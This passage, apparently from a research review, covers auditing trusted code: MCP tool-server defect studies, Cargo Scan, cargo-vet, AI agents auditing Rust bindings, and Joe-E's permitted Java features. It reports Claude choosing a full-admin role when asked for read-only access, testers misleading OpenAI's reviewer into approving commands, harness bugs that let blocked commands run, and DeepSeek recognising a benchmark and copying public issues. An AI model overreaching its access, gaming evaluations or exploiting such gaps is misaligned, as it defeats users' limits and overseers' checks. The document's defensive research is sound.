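OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, and 99.3% of attacks of several kinds that planted instructions for the agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not a security guarantee and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

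Unlike a sandbox, a reviewing model can evaluate an action's purpose. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewing model blocked the action, which involved excess authority that a memory check would not have caught.

Auto mode also ignores rules that allow every shell command or any program run through a common interpreter, because those commands would otherwise skip the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Safe Haskell's list of forbidden extensions had the same problem.

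### Errors in permission checks

Even well-chosen settings are useless if the harness applies them incorrectly. Anthropic's documentation notes two such problems that it fixed after July 2026.

Before version 2.1.285, a user could turn off Claude Code's unsandboxed retry, but a project's settings file could turn it back on. A stranger's repository could therefore loosen a limit the user had set, although the retry still needed whatever approval the permission mode required. Version 2.1.285 made the user's choice take priority. Anthropic describes the old behavior as a difference between versions and doesn't call it a vulnerability, so it may have been a design choice that the company reconsidered. Java similarly prevents a library from approving its own use of native code.

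Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's network filter checked the name of the server a command tried to reach, but not the address behind the name, so an approved name could lead to a service on the user's own machine. A `pathOK` function that approves a file name without following symbolic links has a similar flaw. The filter now looks up the address and refuses local ones unless the user has allowed them. Codex makes a comparable check, which OpenAI says reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

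A third problem is less well documented. Zhou and colleagues write that a regression in Claude Code in March 2026 caused the harness to check only the first command in a line against the user's list of forbidden commands, so a forbidden command later in the line could run. Their source is a user's bug report on GitHub, not an advisory from Anthropic, and the report's title refers to the list of allowed commands instead. Checking every command in the line would generally fix either version of the error. Claude Code does this for `excludedCommands`, where a line leaves the sandbox only if every command in it matches an entry.

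These case reports show that such errors happen, but not how often. Estimating a rate would require running the same tests on many versions of a harness, or finding out how many users had settings that an error affected.

### Defect rates in tool servers

Researchers have tried to measure rates for tool servers, which are easier to study because many are open source. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server describes its tools to the harness, which passes the descriptions to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server. Each server an agent uses is part of its tool library.

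*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a static analysis, which examines code without running it, of 1,899 open-source servers. The analysis found general software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), static analysis flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers (66%) as breaking policies on file access.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest of these studies to measure its own false positives. Kraishan downloaded code for 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry and searched it for 31 text patterns associated with security problems. At least one pattern appeared in 15.2% of the servers, and 11.1% had a finding he classed as high severity. After allowing for false positives, he estimated the high-severity rate at roughly 7.6%.

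| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | Static analysis and an MCP scanner | 7.2% with a general vulnerability |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 servers | Static analysis of file access | 66% flagged |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | Text patterns, with a sample checked by hand | 11.1% flagged as high severity, about 7.6% after correction |

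Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. A scanner's flag is only a reason to look more closely. *My Credentials, Please* later ran selected servers in a sandbox to check whether the problems were real, so its 66% figure counts suspected cases, not confirmed ones.

False positives can also greatly inflate a scanner's counts. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. For command injection, in which text from a caller ends up as part of a shell command, only seven of 42 were correct, because a text pattern can't show whether the caller's text ever reaches the shell. Correcting for false positives reduced the estimated share of servers with this flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%. His corrected figures are still minimums because they don't include flaws the scanner missed.

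In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser ran a larger search, using AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 MCP repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Exploitability is a stricter test than Kraishan's, because an attacker may be unable to reach a real mistake in the code.

Most of the severe problems in Kraishan's census were simpler than command injection. After correction, about 6.8% of servers were open to the network without authentication, usually because of three settings common in templates for new servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers running on the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access. Some of these servers may offer only public information, which needs no login. But Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access controls, which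 is much harder to justify.

These studies include more information about excess authority than the research on Rust and Java, but large gaps remain. Kraishan estimated that 0.21% of servers request unnecessarily broad permissions. None of his eight categories covers a tool that lets a caller out of its permitted folder, the failure that `pathOK` should prevent.

That failure is common among confirmed vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents 24 from public records, most of which involve command injection, running an attacker's code, or path traversal (a file path that leads outside the permitted folder). The search began with 119 records, many of which merely contained the letters "MCP". *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a similar search that kept 35 of 116 records, then added 18 problems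 reported on GitHub. These collections show which kinds of mistake people have reported, but not what share of servers contain them.

The percentage of servers with defects also overstates the risk to users if few people install the unpopular or abandoned ones. Half of the servers that Kraishan scanned had no GitHub stars, which are a rough measure of popularity, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classifies more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of low value. But users can't rely on popularity alone, since 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers in Kraishan's census had a high-severity finding before correction.

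### Servers that change after approval

A user who installs a server usually trusts it as it is that day. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their descriptions, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

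The 40.6% figure probably overstates the danger, because Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, and some rewrites may only have corrected a typo. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved to a different host. An agent connected to one of these would start sending its requests, and perhaps its user's data, to the new host without any notice from the protocol. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

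Changes to the tools themselves are even harder to see. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a new version could make a tool delete files that it used to only read, and the registry entry could look the same.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests both may be signs of careless development and doesn't claim that one causes the other.

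### Evidence for each kind of erosion

There is little evidence that the trusted code in agent harnesses is growing. None of these studies tracked the size of tool libraries over time. Kraishan found that 11.1% of servers with several versions had added a package and 9.4% had removed one. The difference is small, and the figures don't measure how much code the packages contained.

There is also little evidence about how widely a problem in one package can spread through dependencies. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* warns of "supply-chain monocultures", in which many servers depend on the same packages. A bug in one package could affect all the servers that use it. But researchers haven't traced these dependencies as thoroughly as Mastrangelo and colleagues did for Java.

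The evidence for outdated trust is stronger. The 370 servers that moved to another host show that a user's approval can outlast the conditions under which they gave it, much as a `Trustworthy` label can stay on a module whose interface has become unsound. The data don't show how many of those servers became less safe.

Escape hatches that are open by default are the best documented of the four. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when it is turned on, the unsandboxed retry and the fallback are both enabled by default. Many tool servers similarly accept connections without authentication. Codex is widely used and starts with tighter limits, although some users loosen them.

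An open default is erosion only if protection was once stronger, and Claude Code's defaults have recently become stricter in some ways. Auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules, though they apply again whenever a user leaves it, and a repository can no longer undo a user's decision to turn off the retry. The clearest sign of erosion is the rapid increase in broad permission rules that Anthropic reports in users' own settings, but this is one company's data over a short period.

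## Tests of ways to audit trusted code

An auditor of trusted code must choose which parts to read and decide whether they are correct. In *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a study of Rust developers, only 24% of survey respondents reviewed their dependencies, and respondents said reviewing every change was infeasible. Some tools reduce this work by listing the places where code could do harm or by letting teams share past reviews. Researchers have also tested AI agents that read the code and write programs to demonstrate the defects they find.

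### What Cargo Scan counts as an effect

Searching a Rust package for the word `unsafe` misses code that is dangerous for other reasons. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hyper, a popular library for web clients and servers. Its function `bind` starts listening for network connections, but it contains no unsafe code and appears only to create an object. The network call is inside another function that `bind` uses. A team would have to read about 160,000 lines in 30 packages to be sure of finding every such call by hand.

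Zoghbi and colleagues built Cargo Scan to find these places automatically. It searches a package's source code for what they call effects. Their definition is broader than an interaction with the outside world, because it also covers unsafe operations on memory. Cargo Scan flags three groups of effects:

- operations that require `unsafe`, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function, as well as declarations of C functions
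- calls to the parts of the standard library that reach files, the network, other programs and similar resources, or to packages that call the operating system directly
- the creation of a closure or function pointer (a value that holds code to run later), if that code may contain an effect

Cargo Scan flags closures where a program creates them, not where it runs them, which saves auditors a lot of reading. Rust programs constantly pass closures to functions such as `map`, which applies a closure to every item in a list. If Cargo Scan flagged closures where they run, it would flag every use of `map`, although most closures only compute something. Cargo Scan also doesn't count ordinary changes to memory as effects, because Rust's type system already controls them.

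Cargo Scan finds effects by comparing each call and expression with a list of known patterns. When the version of a function that runs depends on a type known only at runtime, Cargo Scan combines the effects of every version it finds in the package, much as Evans and colleagues did in their conservative analysis.

### How a mark reaches the callers

Cargo Scan shows each effect to the auditor in a code editor, and the auditor gives it one of three marks. An effect is *safe* if the surrounding code shows that it can't do harm. For example, a program might check that a list has at least three elements before reading the third one without a bounds check. An effect is *unsafe* if the surrounding code shows that it is dangerous. It is *caller-checked* if the answer depends on how other code uses the function, as in this slightly simplified example from the paper:

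```
fn read_file(f: &Path) -> String {
  read_to_string(f).unwrap()
}
```

`read_file` is harmless in a program that reads its own configuration file, but dangerous if a stranger can choose the path. When the auditor marks it as caller-checked, Cargo Scan uses its *call graph*, a map of which functions call which, to flag every call to `read_file` for the auditor to judge. If the path in one of those calls came from the calling function's own caller, the auditor can mark that call as caller-checked too, and Cargo Scan then flags every call to the calling function.

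A mark may reach a public function, which other packages can call. Cargo Scan saves the marks in an audit file, so when someone audits a package that uses that function, the tool flags the call. That auditor has to check only how their own package uses the function and doesn't need to read the library's code.

Zoghbi and colleagues argue that catching real bugs requires this kind of tracking. The package `rust-embed` copies files from a chosen folder into a program. In debug mode it reads them from the disk instead, and in 2021 developers learned that a missing path check let it read files outside the folder. The function that read the disk and the code that should have checked the path were in different packages, and a search for `unsafe` would not have led to the bug. This is the same failure as a weak `pathOK`. A reviewer of the first package could have used a caller-checked mark to warn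 reviewers of the second. The paper uses this example as motivation and doesn't report testing Cargo Scan on the faulty version.

Most projects have dependencies that nobody has audited. For these dependencies, Cargo Scan can generate a *default audit*, which marks every effect as caller-checked. This is the most cautious assumption, but it can still save work, because the tool then shows only the effects that the main program can reach.

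### The audit of hyper

Zoghbi and colleagues fully audited hyper and the six packages it needs in its default configuration. On average, 30.8% of the effects in a package were caller-checked, so the auditors could judge the other 69.2% from the surrounding code. To trace a caller-checked effect to its end, they had to look at 3.1 places on average, including the place where it started. About 5% of public functions ended up marked caller-checked.

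They then turned on all of hyper's optional features, which raised the total to 30 packages, and used default audits for the dependencies. Cargo Scan flagged 17 of the packages for review. If a function contained an effect, they counted the whole function as read. On that basis, they read a median of 0.4% of a package's lines (0.2% in the paper's abstract), but the mean was 13.1% because a few packages needed far more reading.

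Averages also make default audits look more helpful than they were. For the seven packages in the first audit, default audits reduced the average share of code to read from 28.1% to 12.4%. But the total fell only from 4,292 lines to 3,145, or 27%, because most of those lines were in hyper and a package called `bytes`, where default audits cut the lines to read by only 20% and 23%.

In a separate scan of the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages, 3,434 had no effects, and about 3% of the packages contained about 85% of all effects. Zoghbi and colleagues scanned each package without its dependencies, so a package with no effects of its own could still call another one that deletes files. They therefore go too far when they conclude that developers can use the 3,434 without human review.

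The evaluation measures how much code the auditors read. It doesn't report whether they found bugs in hyper, and no second team audited the same code without the tool. Zoghbi and colleagues say they have used Cargo Scan for over a year on a commercial product, and that reviews of new packages now take a few hours instead of several days. This is an encouraging but informal observation by the tool's own developers.

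### Code that Cargo Scan doesn't flag

A Rust package can include a build script, which runs on the developer's computer during compilation. Cargo Scan doesn't analyze what these scripts do, so a malicious one could steal files before the finished program ran. The tool also can't limit a review to what changed between two versions of a package.

Cargo Scan can also miss the cause of a memory bug because it doesn't flag ordinary changes to memory. In the earlier `Vec` example, `make_room` only raises a recorded number, so it contains nothing that Cargo Scan would flag. Cargo Scan would flag the unsafe write that later goes wrong, but that code would look correct to someone who didn't know about `make_room`. Many of the memory bugs in Qin and colleagues' collection began in safe code, and auditors who read only the flagged functions could miss bugs like these.

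The tool also leaves the final judgment to a person. Two auditors could mark the same file access differently because they differ in experience or expect different attacks.

### Shared audits and trust scores

Mozilla's tool cargo-vet records who has audited which packages. As Mozilla's *How it Works* explains, a team that installs it doesn't have to audit its existing dependencies, which go on a list of exemptions. After that, the project's automated checks reject any new or updated package unless the team has audited it or imported an audit from an organization it trusts, such as Mozilla. If someone has already audited another version of the package, cargo-vet shows only the differences. In an example in Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, this cuts a review from 2,033 lines to 17.

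An audit in cargo-vet certifies that a package meets a stated standard. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines `safe-to-run`, which means a developer can run the package on their own computer without surprises such as access to unrelated files. The stricter `safe-to-deploy` means the package won't introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. To certify a package as `safe-to-deploy`, auditors don't have to check all of its logic, but they must understand every unsafe block and every use of features such as file access. Cargo Scan can help them find those places. It also records more detail than a cargo-vet audit, which approves a package as a whole and can mention a risky function only in free-text notes.

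Fuchsia, Google's operating system project, has added its own grades for the risk of undefined behavior. Only designated unsafe-code reviewers may award them, except that any trusted developer may give the best grade to a package with no unsafe code. Reviewers can also record that a package fails a standard, which overrides an exemption. Most of the developers Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed had no written rules like these.

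Exemptions are a weak point in cargo-vet because they let a project pass its checks even if nobody has read any of its older dependencies. GHC similarly trusts every package by default, but cargo-vet at least keeps a list of the unread dependencies.

*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much a developer has to take on faith when choosing a package. The tool starts with a set of assumptions, such as "this author is trustworthy", and gives each one a weight. It then finds the set with the lowest total weight from which it follows that the package is safe. In the paper's example, a developer could accept a text-search package because many people download it, for a total of 50, or trust its author and the author of its one dependency, for a total of 45. The tool therefore reports 45. The default weights came from trial and error, and users can change them.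 The assumptions draw on download counts, authors, cargo-vet audits and Cargo Scan's results.

To test the tool, Hassnain and colleagues made fake versions of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages, changing only the name and author. The tool labeled most of them "critical", its worst label, but labeled 25 "safe", probably because they had no effects and depended only on safe packages. The safe labels are less concerning because the fakes contained no malicious code, and a real attack would usually have to add an effect. The tool did label a real malicious package, `faster_log`, as critical.

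The tool did worse on legitimate packages with bugs. The team ran it on 592 package versions with known security problems, after removing its access to the database that lists them. It rated most of them "safe" or "low severity". Many of these packages are popular, and popularity lowers a package's trust cost. A low trust cost is therefore some evidence that a package isn't an impostor, but poor evidence that its code is correct.

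### Safety conditions as tags

An auditor who reaches an unsafe function needs to know what its callers must guarantee. Earlier work led by Rao showed that comments stating these conditions are often missing in Rust operating systems. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing free-form comments with 21 standard tags. For example, `Align` means a memory address must be a multiple of a certain number, and `Init` means memory must already contain valid data. The tags could describe the conditions for 96.1% of the 516 public unsafe functions counted in Rust's standard library.

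Trust in a library can become outdated when a new version changes the conditions for calling a function, and tags can help catch such changes. Suppose a library function reads eight bytes from any address, and a new version uses an operation that works only if the address is a multiple of eight. The function's type stays the same, so the compiler doesn't warn callers, and code that was correct may now have undefined behavior. If the developers add `Align` to the function's tags, a checking tool reports every call whose author hasn't acknowledged the new condition.

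The check confirms that a caller has written down the tag, but it can't verify that the condition is true. It also depends on the library's developers to add the tag.

Rao and colleagues used three rules to find missing conditions. A function must meet or document the conditions of any unsafe function it calls. If a function relies on data stored in an object, every function that creates such an object must ensure the data is valid or document what it needs to do so. If other code can change that data directly, the documentation must specify which values are allowed. They found, for example, that the documentation for `Box::from_raw_in` omitted the condition that the pointer's memory had to come from a particular allocator, which `Box` relies on when it frees the memory.

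In total they corrected the documentation of 27 functions, and the Rust Project accepted all the corrections, so even the most closely watched unsafe code in Rust had gaps in its documentation. The team has also proposed the tags as an official Rust feature, but that proposal is still under discussion, according to the paper.

### AI agents as auditors of git2

Momeu and Sen tested whether AI agents can decide if code is wrong, which the tools described so far don't do. Their main experiment used git2, a Rust binding to the version-control library libgit2. They gave an agent the code and told it to find defects. The agent could read both the Rust and the C side, write and run programs, and read the internet but not post anything.

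The team ran 24 audits in eight groups of three. Six groups used an open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The groups differed in how much written guidance the agent got, from none to a full set of instructions. The 24 audits cost $87 in total.

Nobody knows how many defects git2 has, so Momeu and Sen could not calculate what share the agents found. They counted defects that weren't already public, because an agent could copy public ones from the project's issue tracker. In 15 of the 18 DeepSeek audits, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark, and in several audits it did reproduce the listed issues before looking for new ones.

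The agents reported 838 findings. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged each one by reading the code and the evidence, without information about which model or guidance had produced it. It rated one finding false, a report of a crash that the function's documentation already described. It rated nine others uncertain and 46 trivial.

This is far better than the older scanners that Tan and Croft used, whose warnings were almost all false. But the 838 findings describe only 116 distinct defects, because the audits kept reporting the same problems, many of them already public. For example, 21 of the 24 audits reported the same public bug, which let two threads use the same repository data at once.

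### Findings without evidence

Agents often didn't support their findings with a test. When Claude wasn't told to provide evidence, its three audits produced 99 findings, only three of which included a report from a *sanitizer*, a tool that detects memory or threading errors while a program runs.

Momeu and Sen argue that agents can recognize these bugs just by reading. They point to 231 findings for which the agent had stored no program run, all of which the judge considered real. This isn't surprising, because they selected these from findings about defects that at least one audit had confirmed with a sanitizer or Miri.

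A report on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, describes another agent-assisted audit of Rust code and treats such evidence as essential. It says that findings based only on reading the code are where most AI-assisted security work turns into "noise". The auditors discarded or downgraded any suspected defect that had no working program to demonstrate it. The two accounts may differ partly because Momeu and Sen's judge never ran anything. The Openwall audit's findings included six in OpenAI's Codex. When agents reran the programs stored with a random sample of findings, 31 of 33 gave the recorded result, one did so in part and one failed. Another 17 findings in the sample had no program to run.

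Momeu and Sen wrote *triage rules* for what an agent must do before it reports a suspected defect, to make findings easier to check. The agent must investigate every suspicion until it becomes a finding or turns out to be wrong. Each finding must describe one underlying cause that a single fix would remove. The agent must also provide the strongest evidence the defect allows and claim no more than that evidence shows.

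| Evidence | When to use it | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | A program can trigger the defect | The program, the command that runs it and its output |
| Witness | Nothing triggers the defect, but the agent can measure it | A change to the code or a measurement, with its output |
| Review | The defect is a matter of judgment | A record of another agent's failed attempt to refute the finding |

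A reproducer also has to stay within the limits the finding concerns. For example, a program meant to show that a safe interface is unsound must not contain unsafe code, and the Rust compiler can enforce this.

### What guidance changed

The guidance had three parts besides the triage rules. One told the agent to look for undefined behavior, incomplete conditions on unsafe functions, and differences from the C library. Another listed common causes of undefined behavior, and the third gave a target of 25 findings.

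| Model | Guidance | New defects in each audit | Findings that met the triage rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 15, 19, 28 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All four parts | 12, 18, 16 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | 18, 0, 14 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Objectives | 7, 1, 5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Common causes | 17, 17, 15 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Triage rules | 2, 7, 9 | 78% |
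| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Target | 30, 30, 22 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four parts | 14, 20, 18 | 74% |

The triage rules improved the evidence for findings. At least 74% of findings met the rules when the agent had seen them, compared with at most 51% when it hadn't. But the rules didn't help agents find more defects, and they may have discouraged agents from reporting real ones. With all the guidance, Claude left out of its reports 28 suspected defects that the judge thought were real, often because it had no program to demonstrate them. Without guidance, it left out 13.

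Setting a target number of findings led DeepSeek to find more new defects, but made no such difference for Claude. When asked for at least 60 findings in an extra audit, Claude stopped after 16 minutes with 26. With full guidance, the two models found similar numbers of new defects, at about $0.17 each with DeepSeek and $0.67 each with Claude.

### Missing conditions on unsafe functions

The agents were weakest at checking the documented conditions of unsafe functions, which Momeu and Sen call contracts. Without instructions to look at contracts, no audit found a missing condition that wasn't already public. With those instructions, agents found at most three contract defects per audit.

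The 24 audits produced only 17 such findings, and nine of those were supported by argument alone. Six included a program that followed the documentation and still had undefined behavior. Four of those six described the same omission, in the documentation of a function that takes ownership of a pointer without this being documented.

It is also unclear how serious these defects are. The judge considered 14 of the 17 trivial, while a second AI model that graded the same findings considered 14 of them real and one false. The two models agreed on nearly everything else. People might disagree here too, since there is no fixed standard for how complete a comment has to be. This part of the study is therefore better evidence of how rarely the agents looked than of how accurate they were.

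Agents did much better with some other instructions. In a single audit, Claude looked for unnecessary unsafe code in git2 and removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword. The package's tests still passed. Changes like these would reduce the trusted computing base, but Momeu and Sen did not submit them to git2's maintainers.

### Repeated audits find different defects

The same model with the same instructions found different defects each time. DeepSeek's three audits without guidance found 23 new defects in total, but none appeared in all three. Even in the most consistent groups, fewer than half of the new defects appeared in all three audits.

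Across all 24 audits, the agents found 51 new defects, 15 of which appeared in only one audit. One of DeepSeek's audits found nothing new in code where other audits found dozens of defects. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a library is sound. Momeu and Sen suggest spending a budget on several cheap audits instead of one long one, but they did not test this.

### CRUSTIFY on 16 packages

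Momeu and Sen used these lessons to add an auditor to CRUSTIFY, the system that had earlier written Rust bindings for C libraries. The auditor's instructions include the objectives, triage rules and target, but not the list of common causes, which hadn't helped agents find more.

They ran it on 16 widely used packages, including bindings to the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. It found 284 distinct defects, between three and 61 in each package. Of these, 225 were undefined behavior, 36 were incomplete contracts and 23 were *behavioral divergences*, in which the Rust package behaves differently from the code it wraps. In all but eight cases, the evidence included a program that other agents reran. Safe code alone could trigger 202 of the 225 cases of undefined behavior.

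One of the bugs in the OpenSSL binding involved the function `init`, which gives a certificate to the C library, runs some of the caller's code and then cleans up. The cleanup left the C library with a pointer to the certificate. According to a comment, programs could call `verify_cert` only while `init` was running. But Rust's types didn't enforce this, so a program could free the certificate and then call `verify_cert`, making the C library write to freed memory. The binding's maintainers fixed the bug by clearing the pointer, so a late call now returns an error.

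Momeu and Sen reported 83 of the 284 defects to maintainers, who had fixed 26 and rejected none by November 24, 2026. The other 57 were still open. Maintainers had also fixed 30 defects that the team hadn't reported. These fixes are the best evidence that the findings are real, because they don't depend on an AI judge. Of the other unreported defects, the team still plans to deal with 120 and decided not to send 51, which were trivial or already known.

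The median cost of an audit was $44, with a range of $13 to $251. The amount of work varied between audits, and the most expensive one took 18 separate runs over three days. These costs exclude the time people spent reviewing each report and rerunning its program before sending it.

### Limits of the agent study

The comparison of different kinds of guidance used only one package, git2, and Momeu and Sen had developed their instructions on it. The instructions may therefore suit git2 better than other code. Each group had only three audits, which differed widely, and the team ran no statistical tests.

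No person graded the 838 findings. The main judge and the second grader are both Anthropic models, and the second grader also carried out some of the audits. Models from one company might share blind spots and accept the same wrong argument. Maintainers' fixes reduce this concern for the larger set of packages, but only for the defects that maintainers have handled.

The total number of defects in these packages is unknown, so the 284 found could be most of them or a small part. To get around this, researchers sometimes plant defects and count how many an auditor finds, but the agents in this study audited unmodified code. Momeu and Sen also didn't run a conventional scanner or a fuzzer on the same versions, so the study doesn't show what those tools would have caught.

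Most of the defects are also hard to exploit. They require a program that uses the library in an unusual way, and normally the library's user, not an attacker, writes that program. This is less reassuring when a language model writes it, as the `ssh2` example showed.

### Lists of places and demonstrated defects

Cargo Scan and CRUSTIFY fail in nearly opposite ways. Cargo Scan lists every effect that matches its patterns, and should produce the same list each time it scans the same code. An auditor who finishes the list knows which places someone has examined, but every decision about them could still be wrong. With CRUSTIFY, an agent's reproducer is strong evidence that a particular defect exists, but the agent's report gives little idea of what the agent missed.

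Cargo Scan and Momeu and Sen's study also cover different harms. Cargo Scan flags file and network access as well as unsafe code, while the agents in the study mostly looked for undefined behavior and differences from a C library. Sanitizers, which confirmed many of those bugs, can't detect when a function leaves memory intact but breaks the rules it is meant to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such mistakes, and the simplest worked best. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that one successful method was to have the model try to prove a program correct and to treat each failed step as a possible bug.

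When Claude tried to prove that safe Rust code is always type-safe, it found a five-line program, with no unsafe code, that reads freed memory. The cause was a Rust compiler bug more than seven years old, which no library audit would have found. Faisal also reports more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

Repeated audits can miss defects. In 2021, Rudra found two bugs in Rust's standard library. Five years later, Bae, who had worked on Rudra, used an AI system at Microsoft to search the library again. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several new memory bugs, some of them in unsafe code that relies on a caller's code to behave correctly, which is a kind of mistake Rudra had looked for.

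Only a proof can rule out a whole class of defects, and only for the code and properties it covers. RustBelt provided such proofs for a few simplified libraries. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services have run a public contest to verify Rust's standard library with several tools, according to the foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Zoghbi and colleagues consider verification too laborious to apply to every Rust package, but suggest that Cargo Scan could help people choose which code to verify first.

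## Auditing libraries that grant authority: past reviews and current guidance

A tool library can be free of memory errors and still give an agent's code too much power. Researchers faced this problem long before AI agents, when they built systems to run untrusted plugins, advertisements and web applications. They examined the libraries that gave this code access to files and web pages. In all three systems described here, the library or its list of permitted functions let code do something the designers had meant to forbid. Findings like these support some of the current advice for tool libraries, but researchers have tested little of that advice directly.

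### The DarpaBrowser

In the early 2000s, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a research project called the DarpaBrowser. Its developers wanted a web browser that would stay safe even if its renderer, the part that displays pages, was malicious. They wrote it in E, an *object-capability language*, in which a program can use a file or network connection only if it holds a reference to the object that represents that file or connection, so every reference is a capability.

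*Object capabilities and their benefits* (Koppmann, 2021) describes the browser's parts. A file manager called CapDesk launched applications. PowerBox gave each application the permissions agreed at installation and asked the user when an application requested more. The browser, CapBrowser, could work with different renderers. PowerBox was small enough to audit. The rest of the code was larger, but it could do little damage because it never held the necessary capabilities.

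To test this design, the developers wrote a renderer that tried to reach the user's data. It failed inside CapBrowser but succeeded in a version of the browser without the confinement. The success makes the failure more convincing, because it shows that the attack could work.

The developers had built the system with Java's standard library, in which `new File(name)` gives a program an object for whatever file it names. A renderer that could call it would escape its restrictions, so the developers also had to decide which Java functions E programs could use, a job they called *taming*.

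David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser's security in 2002, including E's database of permitted Java functions. According to *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010), the reviewers found that the database permitted a number of methods that broke the language's capability rules. A test with one hostile renderer can easily miss such mistakes because it covers only the attacks its author thought of.

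The reviewers still considered E's approach promising, and concluded that the task was "at or beyond the state of the art in security", according to ERights, the E project's website. Of the two reviewers, Tribble had contributed to E and Wagner later helped to design a similar language, so their praise is weaker evidence than the mistakes they reported.

The DarpaBrowser tried to limit what a compromised renderer could do even while it displayed an honest page. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, a developer of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, questioned this goal, arguing that it makes the privileged part of the browser as complex as the renderer for an uncertain gain in security. If so, the trusted computing base would be too large to audit well. Koppmann's account of a small PowerBox suggests otherwise, but neither source gives a line count, and they may be describing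 different parts of the browser.

### Joe-E's list of permitted Java features

Joe-E is a subset of Java that follows the same principles as the language E. Its verifier reads source code and rejects any class, method or field that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Mettler and colleagues made the list by checking each method and leaving out any they were unsure about. They also banned some features of the Java language itself.

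| Java feature | What it would let code do | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `new File(name)` | Open any file by naming it | Not permitted |
| `getParentFile()` | Climb from one folder to the root of the disk | Not permitted |
| `new File(dir, name)` | Open any file, if `dir` is null | Not permitted, but a wrapper offers a safe version |
| Reflection that ignores `private` | Read or change an object's hidden contents | Not permitted |
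| Changeable global variables | Reach data or capabilities that nobody passed to the code | Global variables must be constant and immutable |
| Exceptions that contain other objects | Receive a capability from code that meant to keep it | Exceptions must be immutable |
| Custom finalizers, which run when Java discards an object | Keep an object that failed its constructor's checks | Not permitted |

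None of the three file functions has a bug. `getParentFile()` works as documented, and a scanner for memory errors would not flag it. It is dangerous only because Mettler and colleagues wanted a `File` object to grant access to one file or folder and nothing above it. Code that could call `getParentFile()` could use a capability for any file to reach the whole disk.

The two-argument constructor is harder to restrict because programs need it. Normally `new File(dir, name)` finds a file inside a folder the program already has access to, which is a safe way to narrow that access. But if `dir` is null, Java treats `name` as a path that can lead anywhere. Mettler and colleagues blocked the constructor and wrote a replacement function that rejects null before calling the constructor. That function is trusted code because it is in a part of Joe-E's library written in unrestricted Java, where the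 verifier doesn't limit what code can call.

The rule about exceptions prevents a leak that a reviewer would miss by reading only the library function. Suppose the function holds a capability for a private folder and passes it to a helper. The helper fails and raises an exception that contains the capability. If the library function doesn't catch it, the exception reaches the untrusted code that made the original call, which can extract the capability and use it. TACIT has a similar rule, and Odersky and colleagues use Scala's compiler to stop exceptions from having capabilities as fields.

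Joe-E's verifier also has to account for calls that don't appear in the source code. For example, when a Java program joins an object to a string, the compiler inserts a call to the object's `toString` method. Joe-E's list excludes some `toString` methods, so the verifier has to determine which one would run.

Mettler and colleagues describe taming as slow and difficult, and call their dependence on it "a substantial weakness in our approach". They knew about the mistakes in E's database and tried to be more conservative, but they acknowledge they may have permitted something unsafe. They don't report that anyone else checked the list. They hoped for tools that would automate some of the decisions or check them. Cargo Scan now finds calls to functions with effects in Rust code, but a person still has to judge each one.

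TACIT depends on a similar list. Its safe mode lets an agent's code use most of Scala's standard library, but not the global functions for printing. The code can also use Java's `Class`, but not its reflection methods. Odersky and colleagues describe this part of the library as "assumed safe" and don't report a review of it.

### A null byte in Joe-E's file library

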